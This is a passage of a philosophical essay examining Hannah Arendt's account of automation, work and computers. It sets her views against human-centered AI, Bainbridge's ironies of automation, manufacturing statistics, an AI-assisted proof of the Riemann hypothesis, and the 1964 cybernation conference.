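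T. may only have been bored or cold, so his gesture is weak evidence for Anders's conclusion. But Anders describes a kind of adjustment that Arendt leaves out. For her, the machine governs the worker's body only during the task, but a man who wishes he were as precise as a lathe still judges himself by the machine's standard after work. Anders also compares people with their products and finds that people feel inferior, whereas Arendt asks what happens to the product's place in the world.

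In §20, Arendt cites Anders's book for its essay on the atom bomb. Anders had argued that nuclear tests were no longer experiments, because an experiment takes place in a limited, isolated space and the effects of the new bombs reached around the globe. Arendt found this convincing (p. 150). The argument also suits her own question better than the story about T. does, since it concerns what a technology does to the world, regardless of how its makers feel about themselves.

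### Human-centered AI

The German engineers' hope of the 1950s, that machines could be fitted to people, has returned under the name "human-centered AI". IBM's definition, which Olivia Guest quotes in the first version of *What Does ‘Human-Centred AI’ Mean?* (2025), refers to systems that "amplify and augment rather than displace human abilities" and to preserving human control.

*Making sense of the 'Human' in human-centered AI* (2025) uses Arendt to criticize this program. It examines prominent writings on human-centered AI and finds five features in their idea of the human: universalism, individualism, instrumentalism, psychologism and exceptionalism. It contrasts this idea with Arendt's account of human existence as essentially political, and recommends that the field consider the political side of life. For instance, when a hospital buys a diagnostic system, a designer might ask whether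 each doctor finds it easy to use and can overrule it. Someone taking a political view would also ask who decided to buy it and whether the staff and patients had a chance to object.

The criticism of individualism fits Arendt well, since she insists that many different people inhabit the earth and that politics takes place between them. The criticism of exceptionalism fits her less well. If exceptionalism means setting humans apart from every other creature, she does so herself when she denies that animals have biographies. Her argument in §21 also goes further than the paper's recommendation, because she would object to the word "centered" as much as to the way people understand "human". A political idea of the human is richer than a psychological one, but a designer who adopts it may still put humans at the center and treat everything else as there for their use.

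In the published version of her paper, Guest (2026) raises a different problem with the phrase. She describes AI as a relationship in which artifacts appear to perform people's cognitive labor, as an alarm clock does the job of the knocker-upper who once woke people by tapping on their windows. All AI therefore involves human cognition, so it is necessarily human-centered. Her argument resembles Arendt's on p. 147, because a description that is true of every machine gives no basis for preferring one machine to another. Unlike Arendt, Guest then sorts the relationships into harmful displacement, beneficial enhancement and neutral replacement of human cognitive labor.

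Other writers start from Arendt's idea of a shared world. The blog post *the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial* stresses how fragile such worlds are, and cites her warning in the Prologue that people could become slaves "not so much of our machines as of our know-how" (p. 3). This is faithful to Arendt, who worries there about people who can do things they no longer understand or discuss. Longo and Kudina (2026), in *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations*, are more hopeful. They consider people who ask ChatGPT to describe them and then dispute, edit and share the answer, and they argue that even this seemingly private exchange belongs to a common world in which people judge things together. They rely on Arendt's account of appearance and judgment, not her account of machines, but the two are compatible, because someone who rewrites a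 chatbot's description of her is living with a new condition without keeping pace with a machine.

Two uses of a language model can be alike in who is master and who is slave, yet differ on the question Arendt asks on p. 151. A librarian might use a model to correct thousands of errors in a catalogue that readers will consult for decades. A marketing assistant might use the same model to write thousands of product descriptions that nobody will look at after the sale ends. Both control the program, and it spares both a good deal of drudgery, but only the librarian is using it to look after something that lasts.

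## Automation as a process without a separate end

We can ask whether a machine serves the world only if we can distinguish its operation from its product. Arendt thinks automation removes this difference. She argues for this in a short history of technology (pp. 147–152) that relies heavily on *Automation: The Advent of the Automatic Factory* (1952) by John Diebold, the American writer whose forecast about monitoring and control came up earlier.

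### From the steam engine to the continuous process

Arendt's history starts with the steam engine. She thinks the coal that fueled it was new but its principle was not, since people had long used wind and water power. She finds it rather convincing that ancient industry stopped advancing for lack of cheap fuel. The machine tools of this stage imitated the human hand with more force. People still took material from nature and turned it into something else, so nature and the human artifice remained separate.

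Electricity began a different stage. People now start natural processes that would never have happened without them, and they bring nature's forces into a human-made world that used to keep them out. House wiring, for example, carries electric current through the walls of a building that shelters people from lightning. Manufacture also changed, in Diebold's words, from "a series of separate steps" to "a continuous process". Arendt says that this idea produced the assembly line, and that mechanizing the assembly line led to automation. Nuclear technology might be a further stage, in which people handle energies that otherwise occur only beyond the earth. She thinks it could change nature as deeply as electricity changed the human artifice.

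Arendt connects the source of power only loosely to the organization of the factory. In the 1780s, a century before factories had electricity, the American inventor Oliver Evans built a flour mill that ran as a continuous process, with water power moving the grain through every stage and hardly anyone touching it. Diebold also saw less continuity between automation and the industrial revolution than Arendt did. According to Müggenburg and Pias's *Blöde Sklaven oder lebhafte Artefakte?* (2014), people associated "automation" so closely with assembly lines that ten years after his book he felt obliged to explain that he had meant the industrial revolution was over.

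Diebold warned engineers against copying the operator's hand movements, and advised them to redesign or replace the product to suit the machine. Arendt concludes that products will still fulfil certain "basic functions", but that the machine's operation will mainly determine their shape (p. 152). People now design objects around what machines can do, instead of designing machines to make certain objects as they once did. She would call this a reversal of means and ends if she thought the distinction still applied. Even saving labor, the purpose people usually gave for machines, had come to seem too narrow an aim.

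A plastic garden chair molded in one piece, for example, has thin, even walls so that the plastic cools evenly, and sloping sides so that it comes out of the mold. A carpenter would not arrive at that shape, but the chair is still designed for people to sit on, and the company would change the mold if it collapsed under them. Tools have always influenced the shape of things too. Tables have flat tops and straight edges partly because planes and saws produce them easily. Diebold's advice differs in degree, since it gives the machine more influence over the design.

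### The seed and the tree

In her main argument, Arendt compares automated production with natural growth (pp. 150–151). A carpenter makes a table step by step, and the table exists as a table only once the making is over. A tree is not separate from its growth in this way. The seed in a sense already is the tree, and the tree stops existing if the growth stops. It makes no sense to ask whether nature produced the seed for the tree or the tree for the seed. Arendt thinks it has become just as senseless to ask what is the means and what is the end in a world of automatic machines. She calls a movement "automatic" if it is self-moving and "therefore outside the range of wilful and purposeful interference" (p. 151).

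This is partly true of a float glass plant. Molten glass flows from a furnace onto a bath of liquid tin and comes out as an endless ribbon, which machines cut into panes. The furnace runs day and night for ten years or more because cooling would damage it. The managers therefore have a reason to keep making glass even when they have few orders, and to that extent the process governs the product. But a pane already in a window stays there if the plant closes, whereas a tree that has stopped growing is dead. The operators also change the thickness of the ribbon when a customer wants thicker glass. A process can move by itself and still be open to purposeful interference, so the "therefore" in Arendt's definition does not follow.

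*the worlds we can lose when intelligence becomes artificial* quotes Pope Leo's remark that AI systems are more "cultivated" than "built", because developers set up a framework in which the system "grows" and do not design every detail. Such a system fits Arendt's description of natural things better than a glass plant does, since its developers cannot say in advance what each part of the finished model will do. But they decide when to stop training, and the model remains as a file they can copy, sell or delete.

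Arendt uses Heisenberg's comparison of technology to a biological development in the same argument. In the passage she quotes (p. 153), he says that the inborn structures of the human organism are transplanted more and more into people's surroundings. She returns to the image at the end of the book, where she imagines that to somebody watching the earth from a point in the universe, the spread of cars would look like a mutation in which human bodies slowly grew shells of steel (pp. 322–323). The observer would be too far away to see engineers arguing over the design or a town voting on a new road.

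### What automation does to workers

Arendt makes three claims about machines and people that are easy to confuse. The first is that a machine guides the worker's body (p. 147). The second is that automation replaces the worker, including the brain power needed for monitoring and control (p. 149, note 12). The third is that automation may draw all human productivity into "an enormously intensified life process" (p. 132). Once a robot replaces a worker, she no longer has to keep up with it, so the first claim stops being true of her when the second becomes true. The third claim is about what happens to things, and its truth doesn't depend on what happens to her job.

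Arendt considers the intensified life process the greatest danger of automation, more serious than the mechanization of life that other critics deplored. She argues that production can go on without end only if people keep needing more (pp. 125–126). Since someone with a sound chair does not need another, people must consume houses, furniture and cars almost as if these were food. This describes well the pressure on a company that has to sell as many chairs next year as it did this year, but the pressure comes from having to sell, and a company of hand workers would feel it too. A fully automatic foundry can make water pipes that last a century under a street, and it can make fewer once the town has enough.

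In the note on p. 149, Arendt also disagrees with writers who wanted to save the craftsman from automation. She replies that the craftsman had left the factory long before, since the people there "have always been laborers", and that automation therefore releases labor, not work. She scorns Diebold's hope that repair jobs, which may never become entirely automatic, could be as satisfying as making something new. She is equally scornful of theorists who offered factory workers good "human relations" as a substitute for craftsmanship. She is mostly right about the history, because the division of labor had broken up many crafts before anyone automated them. But "always" is too strong, since the toolmaker who cut the dies for a car body worked from a plan toward a lasting object, even if the men who pressed the panels did not.

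Diebold expected machines to take over the monitoring as well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why that is harder than it sounds. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the system and take over when it fails. Even a highly motivated person cannot stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Operators also lose skills they do not use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but after months of only watching, the same operator may overshoot and set it swinging. Yet operators have to take over when something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than usual. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which seldom need an operator to step in, may require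 the most spending on training.

Bainbridge's operator is a problem for Arendt's account. During a quiet shift nothing sets the pace of his movements, yet the system has not replaced him. The company employs him to interfere on purpose, which Arendt's definition of "automatic" rules out. Bainbridge also knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. She connects this with the importance of skill to the people who have it. Without skill, she writes, the job is "very boring but very responsible". Arendt had denied that factory workers could get self-respect from their work, but these operators seem to have wanted that. This is only one anecdote about the control systems of the early 1980s. Later software can do more of the watching and diagnosing, so Diebold may still turn out to be right.

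### The forecast of emptied factories

Nearly seven decades after Arendt's forecast in the Prologue, automation has not emptied the factories. The training company Zoe Talent Solutions' *Global Manufacturing Employment Statistics 2026* (2026) puts the number of people in manufacturing at more than 540 million, about 16 per cent of the world's workforce, and credits the figure to the International Labour Organization. A training company is not an ideal source, but the forecast would still be wrong unless the figure were far too high. The trade publication People Matters reports that manufacturing's share of all jobs is still rising in Asia and the Pacific. Statistics of this kind, such as the series in Our World in Data's *Manufacturing jobs as a share of total employment* (2025), classify people by industry, so they can include a car company's accountants as well as its assembly-line workers.

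The forecast is more accurate for the United States, where Arendt was writing. Manufacturing's share of non-farm jobs there fell from roughly three in ten in the late 1950s to fewer than one in ten today. Imports account for part of the decline, though, and most of the people who would once have worked in a factory now work in a hospital, a shop or an office, rather than being freed from labor as Arendt expected.

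### Giant computers and the Riemann hypothesis

At the end of her chapter on work, Arendt asks what the "giant computers" of the 1950s had replaced (pp. 170–172). She distinguishes thought, cognition and logical reasoning. Cognition seeks to know something definite and stops when it succeeds, as when an astronomer works out the orbit of a comet. Its results are added to the human artifice "like all other things" (p. 171). Thought has no aim outside itself and produces no results. The astronomer may wonder all her life what it means to live on a small planet, and no discovery will end her wondering. Logical reasoning draws conclusions from premises or applies general rules to particular cases. Arendt regards it as a kind of brain power, comparable to the strength of the body. She says that it compels people as hunger does, so that nobody with a healthy brain can decide that two and two make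 five.

Computers, she argues, replace only this brain power, and they do it by the old method of dividing labor. To multiply six by four, a machine can add six four times, and it is so fast that the extra steps do not matter. The history of computing supports her here. In the 1790s, Gaspard de Prony organized the calculation of French mathematical tables on Adam Smith's principle. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and dozens of people only added and subtracted. Babbage took this as a model for his calculating engines.

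Arendt concludes that computers disprove Hobbes's belief that "reckoning with consequences" is the highest human capacity. She calls such reckoning "worldless" and says it cannot build a world. Amor Mundi's *Hannah Arendt on AI* (2009) explains the term by comparing the world to a mother tongue, which exists before a child is born and lasts only because people keep speaking and changing it together. A chain of deductions, by contrast, would run the same way if only one person existed.

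The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is a hard test for this view. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude, and released it in November 2026. As Williams (2026) points out in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, he published it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, rather than as an ordinary paper in English. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code within about a day. The communities confirmed that it proved the right statement, ran several independent checking programs on it, and certified the proof as correct.

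The checking fits Arendt's description of computers well. Each step is tiny and follows from what came before, and the machine's advantage is getting through millions of them. Finding the proof, however, was cognition by her definition, because the search had a definite aim and ended when Alpöge and Claude reached it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had the idea of combining two approaches that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided the search to a comparable situation in the real problem. After that, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". His example is Claude's suggestion of how long a chain of certain transformations, called theta lifts, the argument should use. Logic can be used to confirm that such a choice works, but not to come up with it. A computer therefore did part of the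 cognition, and Arendt was wrong to limit computers to logical reasoning.

Arendt could reply that Claude is still labor power broken into its simplest motions, because it runs on vast numbers of additions and multiplications. But a joiner's work also consists of muscle contractions, and she does not call it labor for that reason. A better reply is that a proof nobody understands has not really entered the world that people share. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard as saying that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) is a 265-page draft guide to the proof in more familiar terms, but it rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, which is close to Arendt's worry in the Prologue that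 people would need machines "to do our thinking and speaking" (p. 3).

Still, understanding is a stricter test than Arendt applies to other things. Few people who cross a bridge could explain why it stays up, but it is still part of their world. Mathematicians can already rely on the Riemann hypothesis in their own proofs, and several are working to explain it to one another. No theorem could show whether computers think in Arendt's sense, because she defines thought as having no results.

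### Vacant time

Arendt returned to these questions in June 1964 at a New York conference on the "cybercultural revolution", which Bassett's *Anti-computing* reconstructs. Alice Mary Hilton, a programmer and activist, had brought together engineers, trade unionists, civil rights campaigners and others to discuss "cybernation", the combination of automation and computers. Many of them expected it to end most jobs soon. Some looked forward to a flowering of art, science and political life.

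Arendt accepted that cybernation was coming, and took chess computers as an example of what machines could do. She conceded that chess might measure intellectual ability, but denied that it measured anyone's qualifications as a human being. If machines could do what had seemed distinctively human, people would have to look elsewhere for what distinguished them. Müggenburg and Pias find a similar habit among the enthusiasts for cybernation, who defined as human whatever was left once machines had taken over the routine tasks. Such a definition has to be narrowed each time the machines improve. This criticism applies less to Arendt, because she had argued in 1958 that calculation was never the highest human capacity, for reasons that did not depend on what computers could do.

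Arendt was much more pessimistic about free time than most of the audience. She said that the Greek citizen's political duties left him no idle hours, whereas people without jobs would have only "vacant time". In her view, human beings can adapt to almost anything because their surroundings condition them, but vacant time "is not a conditioner" and "is nothingness". This is hard to reconcile with *The Human Condition*, in which everything people live with conditions them. A man without a job still has his days shaped by his home, his street, his neighbors and perhaps a television. She seems to have meant that nothing requires him to get up in the morning.

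Some evidence supports her fear. The sociologist Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that after the textile factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, the unemployed borrowed fewer library books than before, although they had far more time to read. Many of the men could hardly say how they had spent the day. But the villagers were also poor and worried, which the citizens of a rich automated society need not be, and the women still had households to run.

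Others at the conference knew more directly about life without paid work. The auto worker and activist James Boggs said that Black Americans, whom employers hired last and dismissed first, had already been pushed out of work. The feminist writer Betty Friedan said much the same of middle-class housewives. Hilton remarked dryly that leisure always seemed to be something other people couldn't handle. Bassett finds that Arendt had little to say to Boggs or Friedan, since she had chosen to speak about the "average citizen" and no particular group. This was a missed opportunity, because they could have told her what people do with unpaid time.

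Six years later, in *On Violence* (1970), Arendt wrote that the spread of new techniques and machines threatened the existence of whole nations and conceivably of all mankind. She now considered this threat, rather than unemployment, the real issue.
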